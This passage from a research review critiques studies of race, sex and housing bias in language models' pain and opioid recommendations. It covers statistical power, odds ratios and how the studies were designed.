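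A paired comparison removes it. The researcher pairs the Black and White versions of one case, keeping the patient's sex the same, and scores the pair 0 if both patients get the same recommendation, +1 if only the Black patient gets the opioid, and −1 if only the White patient does. The average score is the racial gap. Young and Matthews give the minimum detectable difference for this design as 2.80 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of pairs.

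Suppose 15% of the 80 pairs disagree, about half of them in each direction. Then *s* is √0.15, or 0.39, and the minimum detectable difference is about 12 points instead of 22. Pairing helps more when the model's answers to the two versions of a case agree more often. If they agreed no more often than its answers to two random cases, 48% of the pairs would disagree at an opioid rate of 40%, and the minimum detectable difference would be 22 points, the same as without pairing.

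Even 12 points is an optimistic estimate of the gap this study could detect, because the 80 pairs come from only 40 cases and the male and female versions of a case are likely to give similar results. Running the same prompts more often would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but only more cases would add new kinds of patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, made the same 12 versions of MIMIC-IV emergency records and obtained 2,280 prompts, equivalent to 190 patients. At an outcome rate of 40%, an unpaired comparison of two races in a study that large would usually detect a gap of about 10 points.

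Young and colleagues used univariate analyses, which test one factor at a time and do not by themselves match the answers case by case. Young and Matthews object that the study did not pair answers by random seed or measure how often the models change their answer when given the same prompt. They argue that nobody therefore knows how large a difference had to be for the study to detect it. The 22 points in the illustration are thus a rough guide to the true limit, which could be lower or higher.

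Young and colleagues concluded that race and sex "did not influence" the recommendations, which is a stronger claim than a non-significant result can support. To show that two groups receive the same treatment, a researcher must choose a margin too small to matter and show that the difference lies within it. Equivalence tests check for this, and Young and Matthews later ran them on 17 models.

### From no difference to less bias

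The hospital network, Mass General Brigham, went further in September 2024, announcing that models "displaying no racial or gender discrimination" could reduce bias and improve health equity. Marc Succi, the senior author, who runs a medical technology incubator at the network, said the study showed that AI "has the ability" to do both. He described the models as a second set of eyes for doctors, who would still make the final decision. Young and Enichen called the results "reassuring".

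In the trade press, Healthcare IT News's *AI may help improve equity in pain treatment, MGB study shows* repeated, with little change, the claims that the models displayed no discrimination and could help ensure equitable treatment. The press release lists two limitations, that the study left out patients of mixed race and that it treated sex as either male or female, but does not list the number of cases as one.

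Even if the two models were completely unbiased on these 40 cases, that would not show that they reduce bias in care. No doctor saw their recommendations, so the experiment did not test how doctors would use them. A doctor who doubts a Black patient's account of pain might override the model's advice for that patient but follow it for White patients.

The study also had no human comparison group. Mass General Brigham contrasts the models' result with the known gaps in real prescribing, but those gaps come from hospital records of patients who differed in many ways and whom doctors saw in person. People can also show no difference on written cases. Hoffman and colleagues' medical trainees showed no reliable overall effect of race, so they too would have been judged unbiased by the standard applied to GPT-4 and Gemini.

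Another difficulty is that the experiment used the same description of the pain in all 12 versions of a case. In a hospital, a clinician writes that description knowing who the patient is, and Markowitz found that physicians wrote less about the pain of Black and Asian patients. A model that ignored race would still recommend less treatment if the note made the pain sound milder.

Mass General Brigham also suggests that models could standardize opioid prescribing. A single model used everywhere might do so, but GPT-4 and Gemini differed by a factor of two in their odds of recommending a strong opioid. If hospitals with different patient populations bought different models, patients with the same pain could receive different advice even though each model gave consistent advice across its own patients.

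Evidence against the finding of no difference also appeared almost immediately. In October 2024, Deb and Rodman published a test of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Both models rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients', according to *All Too Human* (2024), a news item from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

### A letter to the journal

In 2025 *PAIN* published a two-page letter by Xiang Liu, Wei Gao and three co-authors, "Addressing algorithmic bias in AI-based pain management". Young and Matthews describe it as a proposal to compare "inference-tuned" models with pretrained ones on this kind of task. "Inference-tuned" probably refers to models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, which became widespread after Young and colleagues ran their test. This extra step could plausibly make bias less likely, by letting a model check its advice against guidelines, or more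 likely, by giving stereotypes more opportunity to affect its reasoning. The proposal does not change the finding on GPT-4 and Gemini, and Young and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

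## Asking models what they believe about race, sex and pain

A model could recommend the same drug for every patient and still repeat false ideas about race when asked about them. Several studies therefore ask models for beliefs or ratings instead of a prescription. A model's "belief" here is only its answer to a question about what is true.

### False statements and pain ratings

In March 2024, Deb and Rodman repeated Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on medical trainees, with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in place of the trainees. Each model rated the pain of a Black patient and a White patient from 0 to 10. It also rated 15 statements about race and biology, 11 of them false, from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true). A false statement rated 4 ("possibly true") or higher counted as a false belief. To match the human data, the prompts included the age, sex and year of training of the original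 trainees, which gave each trainee a "synthetic twin".

| | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of false statements accepted | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| Median pain rating | 6 | 7 | 8 |

On average, Gemini Pro accepted between two and three of the 11 false statements, significantly more than GPT-4 or the trainees, who each accepted about one. Pain ratings did not differ significantly between the models and the trainees, or between Black and White patients. This result does not match the news item from Beth Israel Deaconess, which reported that both models rated Black patients' pain lower.

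Deb and Rodman analyzed the models' and trainees' answers together to estimate the odds of a pain rating above 7. Their main finding was that the more false statements a rater accepted, the lower these odds were for the Black patient relative to the White one. The odds ratio was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). This ratio probably compares a rater who accepts all 11 false statements with one who accepts none, which would explain why the effect looks so large. If so, each extra false statement multiplies the Black patient's relative odds by about 0.80.

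This probably tells us little about the models. The analysis includes the trainees, and Hoffman and colleagues had already found such a link among them, so the human answers could account for much of it. Deb and Rodman write that the link did not differ between humans and models, but the terms in their published table test whether false beliefs go with higher or lower pain ratings in general, not whether they go with a wider racial gap in one kind of rater than in another. Even on the general question, GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 1,313, which rules out almost nothing. When they compared the racial gap in ratings between answers with many false beliefs and answers with few, no single comparison was significant.

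Another difficulty with the synthetic twins is that a model given a trainee's age, sex and year may be predicting what such a trainee would answer. The prompts also seem to have put the cases and the statements about race in the same conversation. A model's earlier answers influence its later ones, so its ratings and beliefs could correlate for that reason alone.

Finally, the models rated pain but did not prescribe anything, and in Young and colleagues' test a lower rating did not mean less treatment.

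### The same question five times

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) put nine questions about race and medicine to four chatbots: ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They asked each question five times, and physicians checked the answers for discredited claims.

One question was about the difference in pain threshold between Black and White patients. GPT-4 answered all five times that there is none, and described the harm that unequal pain treatment does. Bard also said there is no difference, but added an unsupported claim that some Black patients report less pain because they see it as a sign of weakness. Claude asserted a biological difference in only some runs, naming a pain receptor as the cause, so a researcher who asked only once could have missed the problem.

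All four chatbots gave false information about differences in skin thickness but correctly rejected the idea that White people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may have corrected the answers on the most notorious topics, though the companies disclose too little to confirm this. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, since the skin prompt asked the chatbots to describe the differences, which assumes they exist, whereas the brain prompt asked whether there was a difference.

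These chatbots are more than three years old, so their particular errors are weak evidence about current ones. Their sensitivity to wording is more likely to last. None of the chatbots mentioned race when the researchers asked how to calculate lung capacity, but they brought in discredited racial adjustments when asked how to calculate it for a Black man or woman.

### Questions written to provoke bias

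An adversarial question is one written to make a model fail. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026), Akhras, Antaki and colleagues wrote 100 of them about the care of seriously ill and dying patients. Many have a false premise, for example that Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. They put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, and three palliative-care physicians graded every answer.

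A third of the physicians' grades indicated bias (pooled rate 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.40). The most common fault was failing to correct the question's false premise. One question asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to a specialist, given that pain is a natural part of aging. GPT-4o strongly recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of aging. All three physicians graded the answer as biased, although a doctor who followed it would have made the right decision.

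Twenty-five of the questions were about managing pain. Their bias rate did not differ significantly from the rates for the other three areas of care. The highest of the four rates was 0.37, for planning future care. With only 25 questions in each area, the study could have detected only a large difference.

Akhras and colleagues also wrote 84 pairs of neutral questions, in which only the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis changed. They did not vary sex. The physicians compared the two answers in each pair, and the pooled bias rate was 0.26 (0.20 to 0.32). This was only slightly lower than the rate for the provocative questions, though the physicians used different grading rules for the two sets. Twenty-one pairs were about pain, and the bias rate again did not differ significantly between areas of care.

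A rate of 0.26 does not mean that GPT-4o withheld treatment from a quarter of these patients. One pair of questions asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain. GPT-4o's answer was yes for both the White and the Hispanic patient, but for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and possible fears of addiction. All three physicians called this stereotyping, and two thought it could lead a doctor to withhold the drug. That worry is reasonable, but it is about how a doctor might react to the advice. In Q-Pain's format, the two answers would have counted as identical.

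The rate also depends heavily on who is grading. A majority of the physicians found bias in 15% of the neutral pairs, while at least one of them found it in 57%. Their agreement never exceeded 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence intervals account for variation in the questions but not in the graders, so they understate the uncertainty. A useful control would be to give graders two answers about the same patient, which also vary in wording, and see how often they find bias.

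### Agree or disagree

A less open-ended method is to have the model rate its agreement with a statement. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) adapted eight short cases that other researchers had written to test nurses for unconscious bias. After each case, GPT-4 rated statements about treating the patient's pain and about the patient's honesty, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Zack and colleagues changed only the patient's race and gender between versions of a case, and ran each version 25 times.

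GPT-4's ratings differed significantly by race or gender on five of 22 statements, including one that the patient was exaggerating the pain. Its average rating for that statement was 3.84 for White men, 2.76 for Black men and 2.24 for Black women, with 3 being neutral. GPT-4 therefore tended to agree that White men were exaggerating and disagree that Black women were, which is the reverse of the usual stereotype. Training against stereotypes may have overcorrected the model. In another part of the study, an instruction to avoid bias made GPT-4 invent too many female and Black patients, regardless of the disease.

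Another statement was that the patient was abusing Percocet, a drug that contains oxycodone. Black men averaged 2.80, compared with 2.36 for White women and 2.20 for Asian, Black and Hispanic women. All of these averages are on the "disagree" side of neutral. The significant differences that Zack and colleagues report are between Black men and women, not between Black men and White men. They are therefore not clear evidence of racial suspicion, although the pattern resembles the familiar suspicion of Black men as drug-seekers.

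Each of these averages comes from 25 runs of a single case, so GPT-4 might rate a different patient in another way.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, used the same eight cases to test three Chinese models: Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, and collected about 51,000 usable ratings. In two cases, the models agreed more with treating a man's pain than a woman's:

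| Case | Men (standard deviation) | Women (standard deviation) | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.25 (0.51) | 4.12 (0.44) | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Five | 3.24 (0.86) | 3.07 (0.94) | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues write that the models were "more likely to recommend pain medications for males", which makes the result sound larger than it is. In case one, both averages lie between "agree" and "strongly agree", so the models favored treating both men and women. A gap of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 of every 100 ratings being one point higher for men. A gap of about 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual rule of thumb.

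The gaps are nevertheless very unlikely to be due to chance, because each statement received about 2,300 ratings, roughly half for each sex. With that many ratings, even a gap of 0.04 would be statistically significant. The result is good evidence of a small difference in these two cases, but weaker evidence about women's pain in general.

Averaging over three models could also hide a larger gap in one of them. Liu and colleagues single out Qwen for rating women's need for pain medication lower. If Qwen produced the whole gap in case one and contributed a third of the ratings, its own gap would be about 0.4 points. A hospital using Qwen would need that figure rather than the average.

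### Which biological differences are real

A model is sometimes right to treat men and women differently or to mention a patient's ancestry. Its answers are difficult to judge because a single answer can mix true, uncertain and false claims about biology.

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and engineers to try to make ChatGPT fail, a practice known as red teaming. The group tested 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT, and reviewers judged 20% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. In one prompt, a doctor asked at what pain score to consider opioids for a 64-year-old Black man after prostate surgery. GPT-3.5 listed the man's age and race among the factors to consider, on the grounds that some populations may respond differently to pain and opioids.

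When another prompt requested evidence of such differences, GPT-4 answered that women report more intense pain than men and have more chronic pain, that women may need different opioid doses or have different side effects, and that people of African descent may respond differently to opioids because of genes that affect how the body processes drugs. The reviewers flagged this answer as a safety problem.

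The claim about women's pain has good support. Young and Matthews cite a review that describes substantial sex differences in pain, in patients and in laboratory experiments. The same review found inconsistent results on how men and women respond to treatment, so GPT-4's claim about doses is uncertain. Neither claim is a reason to give a woman less medication than a man who reports the same pain from the same injury. If women have more pain on average, more women than men would receive painkillers when equal pain is treated equally.

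A patient's sex matters when it changes the likely diagnosis, so Zack and colleagues left cases of lower abdominal pain out of their diagnostic tests.

GPT-4's claim about African descent has some basis in fact. The liver enzyme CYP2D6 converts codeine into morphine and activates tramadol. Some people inherit gene variants that leave them with little of this enzyme, so codeine hardly relieves their pain. Others convert codeine so quickly that an ordinary dose can be dangerous. These variants are more common in some populations than in others, but every large population has all the main types, and populations within Africa differ widely. Race is therefore a poor guide to a patient's variants, and a genetic test is much better. The enzyme matters little for morphine or hydromorphone, which work without this conversion.

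GPT-3.5's answer about the man with prostate cancer named no drug, no gene and no direction of effect, so a doctor could not use it to choose a better dose. In practice, it could only make the doctor more hesitant about giving opioids to a Black patient.

Other claims are false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. No good evidence supports the idea that Black people are biologically less sensitive to pain. Older formulas for kidney function, a less obvious case, gave Black patients a higher estimate than White patients with the same blood test result. Omiye and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes still recommended these formulas. This could affect pain treatment because morphine's breakdown products build up in people with weak kidneys. A doctor who overestimates a Black patient's kidney function might prescribe too much morphine, so a false belief about race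 can lead to overtreatment as well as undertreatment.

In a bias test, a difference is justified only if the patient's identity adds medically relevant information that the rest of the case does not. If the case already gives the diagnosis, pain score and kidney function, race adds very little.

### From belief to recommendation

People's beliefs and attitudes sometimes predict how they treat patients. False beliefs did so among White medical trainees but not among non-White ones. Akhras and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fiscella and colleagues in which people posing as patients with cancer pain visited physicians who did not know they were part of a study. Physicians with more implicit racial bias, meaning automatic associations rather than stated opinions, prescribed opioids less often to Black patients and more often to White patients.

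Language models' stated beliefs appear only loosely connected to their recommendations, and a model can reject a false belief and then act on it. When participants in Chang and colleagues' event asked directly whether kidney estimates for Black patients need a racial correction, the models usually warned that the correction is no longer recommended. They usually gave no warning when asked to calculate the estimate with the old formula. Changing only the patient's race also altered some treatment plans. The plan for a White patient who had fallen included pain management, but the plan for a Black patient did not. This is a serious failure, but the participants were looking for failures and ran each prompt only once per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

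In the opposite case, GPT-4o accepted the false premise about aging but still recommended the specialist. GPT-4's ratings of patients are also hard to match to its decisions. In Zack and colleagues' cases, it rated White men as the most likely to exaggerate their pain. If those ratings determined its treatment plans, White patients should have fared worst. But in the same study GPT-4 recommended advanced scans 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients, and Young and colleagues found no racial difference in its opioid recommendations. The comparison is only rough because these results come from different sets of cases.

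In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes and treatment on the same cases in nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They changed the tone of the clinical notes rather than the patient's race, for example by writing that a man "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10. The models then answered a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with questions such as how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. Attitudes worsened in every model and every medical condition. Treatment also became less intensive overall, but the amount varied between models and conditions, so worse attitudes did not reliably show how much less treatment a patient would get.

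Direct questions may also miss the associations that matter. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that models that pass standard bias tests can still link social groups with stereotypes in indirect tests. The paper also notes that, in people, such associations predict choices between two candidates better than they predict judgments of one person at a time. Most pain tests present one patient at a time, so a model could have strong associations that hardly affect its answers. Those associations might have more effect if a nurse asked which of two patients to treat first.

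One indirect test is to ask a model to invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Docking, Li and colleagues had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering, write cases of 18 diseases. For the typical disease, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 15 points for GPT-4. Reasoning evidently did not remove the stereotypes. The researchers left the question of whether these associations change clinical decisions to future work.

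To test whether models that accept more false statements also show wider gaps in treatment, researchers would need to ask the same models for both beliefs and prescriptions, in separate conversations so that one answer cannot influence the other. Deb and Rodman had only two models to compare. Gemini Pro accepted more than twice as many false statements as GPT-4, but each model rated Black and White patients' pain similarly.

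## Ten models and 3.4 million answers: more opioids and more suspicion for some groups

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, asked ten language models how risky a patient seemed and what to prescribe. The models recommended opioids more often for some disadvantaged groups, above all homeless patients, and rated many of the same patients as more likely to misuse drugs or ignore medical advice. The team, based mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, posted the study as a preprint in March 2025. Leyfman, an oncologist, summarizes a later, retitled version in *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, and lists the same numbers of cases and answers and the same main findings.

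### The cases and the questions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the study's 1,000 cases of acute pain. Two physicians gave it example cases of their own and adjusted the prompt until the results were consistent. Claude then wrote the cases in batches of 20, and the physicians checked each batch for medical accuracy and for details that might reveal who the patient was. Half of the cases involve pain from cancer, such as a tumor that has spread to the bone, and the other half involve pain from common causes such as appendicitis, kidney stones and injuries. Each case gives a diagnosis, vital signs, a description of the pain and the patient's own pain score, which averages about 6.4 out of 10 in both halves.

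Every case came in 34 versions. The control version said only "patient". The other 33 added a label for race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, employment or housing, or a combination such as Black and homeless. For each version, a model rated the pain, the risks of addiction and drug-seeking, and how well the patient would comply with treatment. It judged whether psychological stress was involved and whether the patient needed treatment for anxiety. It also set the length of treatment, the number of follow-up visits and the level of monitoring, and chose one of eight levels of pain treatment, from no medication to high-dose opioids.

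The 3.4 million answers come from 1,000 cases × 34 versions × 10 models × 10 questions, so each model answered each question once per version. Only a tenth of the answers are about the choice of painkiller. Any one label in the non-cancer cases has 5,000 answers about painkiller choice (500 cases × 10 models).

### Higher opioid rates and higher risk scores

Averaged over the ten models, the results for the control and for the groups at each extreme were:

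| | Unlabeled patient | Highest group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid recommended, cancer | 79.5% | 84.8% (Black unhoused) | 77.2% (non-binary) |
| Opioid recommended, non-cancer | 37.7% | 41.0% (Black unhoused) | 35.7% (middle-income) |
| Addiction risk, non-cancer | 3.38 | 4.35 (White unhoused) | 3.06 (high-income) |
| Drug-seeking risk, non-cancer | 2.54 | 3.27 (Black unhoused) | 2.28 (Black transgender woman) |
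| Compliance, non-cancer | 7.39 | 8.03 (high-income) | 4.66 (unhoused) |
| Stress affects the pain, non-cancer | 49% | 84% (Black unhoused) | 39% (White) |

The preprint's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 38.0% instead of 37.7% for the non-cancer control. According to its abstract, opioid recommendations sometimes exceeded 90% in cancer cases. No group's average in the table is close to that, so the higher figure may come from particular models.

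The models' pain ratings were almost identical for all groups, perhaps because each case stated a pain score that the models could copy. The extra opioid recommendations therefore do not come from rating some patients' pain as worse. The extra opioids mostly replaced anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen.

Omar and colleagues combined three of the ratings into one risk score:

> risk = (addiction risk + drug-seeking risk + (10 − compliance)) / 3

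This gives (3.38 + 2.54 + 2.61)/3, or 2.84, for the unlabeled non-cancer patient. The unhoused patient with no stated race scored 4.27. Lower expected compliance accounts for almost two thirds of the increase, so the study's "suspicion" is mostly an expectation that unhoused patients won't follow their treatment. The ratings for addiction and drug-seeking rose by a point or less, and even the highest of them stayed in the lower half of the scale.

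### How much is race and how much is housing?

For non-cancer pain, the odds ratio for an opioid recommendation, compared with the unlabeled patient, was 1.73 for Black unhoused patients, 1.64 for unhoused patients with no stated race and 1.61 for White unhoused patients. Housing evidently matters much more than race here. Among unhoused patients, the odds were only 7% higher for Black patients than for White patients (1.73/1.61 = 1.07). The gap was similar among gay or lesbian patients, with odds ratios of 1.31 for Black patients and 1.21 for White patients (1.31/1.21 = 1.08). The study compared each group only with the unlabeled patient, so it's unclear whether either of these small racial differences is statistically significant.

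Still, the racial differences lean toward more opioids for Black patients. Six of the ten groups with the highest opioid rates had a label that included "Black". *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, which also used ten models and 34 versions of each patient, had seven Black and seven White versions. If the pain study used the same set, the top ten included six of its seven Black labels and at most three of its seven White ones, because the unhoused patient with no stated race must have taken one of the other four places. This suggests a real but small effect of race.

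Omar and colleagues conclude that the models recommended significantly more opioids to Black patients. But the odds ratios in their main text are for combined labels such as "Black unhoused", and they report none for "Black" or "White" alone. In their table, every group's non-cancer opioid rate was between 35.7% and 41.0%, so the rates for "Black" and "White" alone differed by at most 5.3 percentage points.

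Race made more difference to how the models explained the pain. Their answers listed stress as a factor in the pain for 39% of patients labeled only as White and 49% of unlabeled patients. The odds ratio for this answer was 8.35 for unhoused Black patients and 5.51 for unhoused White patients. Homelessness is stressful, so a higher rate for unhoused patients may be reasonable, but the racial gap among them is harder to justify. A doctor told that stress is involved might take the physical cause less seriously.

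The study provides almost no evidence on differences between men and women. Its main text has no result for "man" or "woman" alone, and most of its findings on gender are about transgender and non-binary patients. In the gastroenterology study, only 8.9% of the patient versions were female, or about three of 34, and these were probably all or mostly transgender women. The finding that some groups were recommended more opioids therefore does not contradict the evidence that women get less pain treatment. Liu and colleagues compared the sexes directly, and their models showed slightly less agreement with treating women's pain.

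### Why the odds ratio is 1.73 and not 1.15

The odds ratio of 1.73 does not seem to fit the percentages. The models recommended opioids for 37.70% of unlabeled non-cancer patients, so the odds were 37.70/62.30, or 0.605. For Black unhoused patients, the odds were 40.98/59.02, or 0.694. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.15.

Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things. The 1.15 pools all the cases. The 1.73 comes from a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical method for data in which many answers belong to the same case. In its simplest form, it treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

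> log-odds of an opioid = *a* + *b* + *u*

*a* is the level for an unlabeled patient in an average case, and *b* is the shift that a label such as "Black unhoused" produces. *b* is a fixed effect, meaning that it is the same for every case. The last term, *u*, is a random effect, which differs from case to case. It is high for a kidney stone, for which models readily recommend opioids, and low for a mild sprain. The label's odds ratio, *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, compares two patients with the same *u*, in effect two versions of the same case.

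An invented set of 100 cases shows why the pooled figure is smaller. In each row of this table, the label multiplies the odds by exactly 1.73:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Opioid rate, unlabeled | Opioid rate, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always gets an opioid | 27 | 99% | 99.4% |
| Borderline | 21 | 50% | 63.4% |
| Almost never gets an opioid | 52 | 1% | 1.7% |
| All cases | 100 | 37.8% | 41.0% |

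The label considerably affects the borderline cases but hardly changes the other 79, where the models were already nearly certain. The overall rate therefore rises by only about three points, and the pooled odds ratio is 1.15. These figures nearly match the real ones, but many other mixtures of cases would also produce them.

Cancer shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Omar and colleagues report an odds ratio of about 111 for cancer cases compared with non-cancer cases, while the raw rates of 79.5% and 37.7% give an odds ratio of only 6.4. Multiplying the odds of every case in the invented set by 111 would raise the overall rate to about 75%, for a pooled odds ratio of 5. The cancer and non-cancer cases are also different vignettes, so the reported odds ratio includes the effects of every other difference between them, not just the effect of changing a label.

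The raw rates are more useful for a hospital that wants to know how many patients would get a different drug. The increase from 37.7% to 41.0% means about three more opioid recommendations per 100 Black unhoused patients, which is a relative increase of 9%, not 73%. The 1.73 figure is more useful for judging what might happen to a patient whose case is borderline.

The scale also affects whether a gap seems to shrink or grow. Omar and colleagues found that most differences in odds were somewhat smaller for cancer pain. For example, the odds ratio for Black transgender women was about 1.28 in non-cancer cases. The regression multiplies this by 0.78 for cancer cases, which gives 1.00, or no difference from the unlabeled cancer patient. But the raw gap for Black unhoused patients was wider in cancer cases (5.3 points) than in non-cancer cases (3.3).

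### Statistical significance with thousands of answers

With 5,000 answers per group, a comparison would usually detect a gap of about 2.7 percentage points even without matching answers by case, and matching them makes smaller gaps detectable. A similar calculation suggests that Young and colleagues' test of GPT-4 and Gemini would usually have missed any racial gap below about 22 points. Their finding of no difference is therefore compatible with a three-point gap in the Mount Sinai study.

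A study this large will also find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter. Black gay and lesbian patients had a risk score 0.042 higher than the unlabeled patient, with a *p*-value of 0.009, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time. The score averages three ratings, so this difference is equivalent to one rating rising by one point in about one answer in eight. Unhoused patients' risk scores were 1.45 higher than the unlabeled patient's, a difference about 35 times as large.

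Testing 33 labels on many outcomes also makes false alarms likely. Omar and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction that Logé and colleagues applied to Q-Pain. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. It is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results, whereas Bonferroni is meant to avoid even one. Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible choice for a study of so many groups, but the weakest findings deserve some caution, such as the odds ratio of 1.21 for White transgender men (*p* = 0.031).

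Some uncertainty remains despite the large number of answers. The 5,000 answers for each label come from just 500 cases and ten models, and an average over the models could hide large differences between them. If one model had caused the whole 3.3-point gap, its own gap would have been 33 points.

### Is an unlabeled patient a neutral baseline?

Comparing every group with a plain "patient" lets researchers test many identities without deciding which one is normal. But the control has no label at all, and adding any label may affect the answer, whichever group it names. Doctors' notes rarely mention a patient's housing or income unless it matters, so a model might treat such a detail as relevant.

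An earlier study by the same group, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), shows this problem in the case of a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of nine models answered that no mental health assessment was needed when the case described the person only as a "patient", but recommended one when it described the patient as gay or transgender. They also recommended one when it described the patient as heterosexual, which prejudice against a minority cannot explain.

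The income labels in the pain study raise a similar doubt. Omar and colleagues emphasize that low-income patients received fewer opioid recommendations than the control (odds ratio 0.78), and suggest that the models associated poverty with risk. But middle-income patients received even fewer (0.72), so the reduction may have come from any mention of income rather than from poverty.

White patients' risk scores were 0.087 lower than the unlabeled control's, and Black men's were 0.068 higher, so the models don't simply treat an unlabeled patient as White. To measure the effect of race, researchers should therefore compare labels that differ only in race, such as "Black unhoused" and "White unhoused".

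### Are more opioids better care?

Omar and colleagues' results show that treatment differs between groups, but not whether the models over-treated the unhoused patients or under-treated the others. The Mount Sinai cases have no agreed right answer, and the researchers compared each group with the control so that they would not need one. In Q-Pain, nearly every patient should get the drug, so any increase would count as an improvement. Clinicians often under-treat Black patients' pain, so a model that recommends more opioids for them might be correcting an injustice, but the Mount Sinai results cannot establish this.

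Omar and colleagues argue that the models prescribe too many opioids to cancer patients in general. Only 46% to 49% of patients with a new cancer diagnosis receive an opioid within two years, while the models recommended one for about 80% of the unlabeled cancer patients. This comparison is weak because the real figures include people with little or no pain, while every vignette describes a patient in acute pain. A better argument is that the average pain was moderate and that guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) encourage doctors to consider weaker options first.

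Opioids are dangerous, so over-prescribing them to one group is also bias, even if it looks generous. The concern is greatest for unhoused patients, who are at higher risk of misuse according to both the models and earlier research. Leyfman, like Omar and colleagues, considers the combination of more opioids and higher risk ratings to be bias rather than acceptable clinical variation.

That is a fair reading of the racial differences, since race adds nothing to a case that already states the diagnosis and pain score. It is less certain for housing, because a person without a home may have nowhere safe to keep medicine and may struggle to return for a follow-up visit. A good doctor might well plan their care differently, but these problems don't seem to justify a stronger drug. A doctor can reasonably give an opioid to a high-risk patient if the pain warrants it, but should then take more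 precautions.

Omar and colleagues report that the models failed to do this, because unhoused patients' higher risk scores did not bring an equal increase in monitoring. But their monitoring score is a poor measure of precautions. It averages the number of days of treatment, the number of follow-up visits and the monitoring level, so a longer prescription counts as closer supervision. Unemployed patients had the highest score in non-cancer cases, at 4.71 compared with 4.42 for the control, and almost all of this difference comes from longer treatment (7.96 days instead of 7.12). White unhoused patients had the shortest treatment of any group in non-cancer cases, which would lower their monitoring score even though a shorter course of opioids is usually safer.

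No one knows why the models recommended more opioids for unhoused patients. Omar and colleagues suggest that the models' training text links homelessness with opioid use. Alternatively, training against stereotypes may have overcorrected the models, which might also explain why GPT-4 rated White men as the most likely to exaggerate their pain. Knowing what text the models were trained on would help, but *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), another study of opioid prescribing by ethnicity, gender and age, notes that the selection of training data is often not transparent.

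Omar and colleagues propose requiring a model to justify any strong opioid for moderate pain, and automatically flagging plans whose monitoring does not match the risk. They did not test either safeguard. These checks could catch a dangerous plan for any patient, but they would not show when a model leaves a group's pain untreated.

### Cases written by a language model

Claude wrote the study's 1,000 cases, which few research teams could have done by hand. This also let the team leave out any sign of the patient's identity and add the labels afterward, which is harder with real hospital notes. The team published the cases, so others can reuse them.

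The physicians edited fewer than 1.5% of the cases, which suggests that the cases are medically plausible, but not that they resemble real hospital patients. Real notes can be incomplete or contradictory, which may leave more room for bias. Cases by a single author may also resemble one another, so 500 of them may contain less information than 500 real cases would.

Models may also respond differently to text they wrote themselves. Omar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the cases in their earlier study of emergency care, so they did not test it. Claude still influenced what the cases contain, such as which symptoms accompany a diagnosis. This influence cannot create a racial difference directly, because each label is added to an identical text, but it could make one larger or smaller by changing how many cases are borderline.

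### The same group's study of emergency care

The team expanded its emergency study for publication in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*, the final version added real patients, using 500 real and 500 synthetic cases, each presented with 31 patient identities and with no identity as a control. Nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about how urgent the case was, what tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

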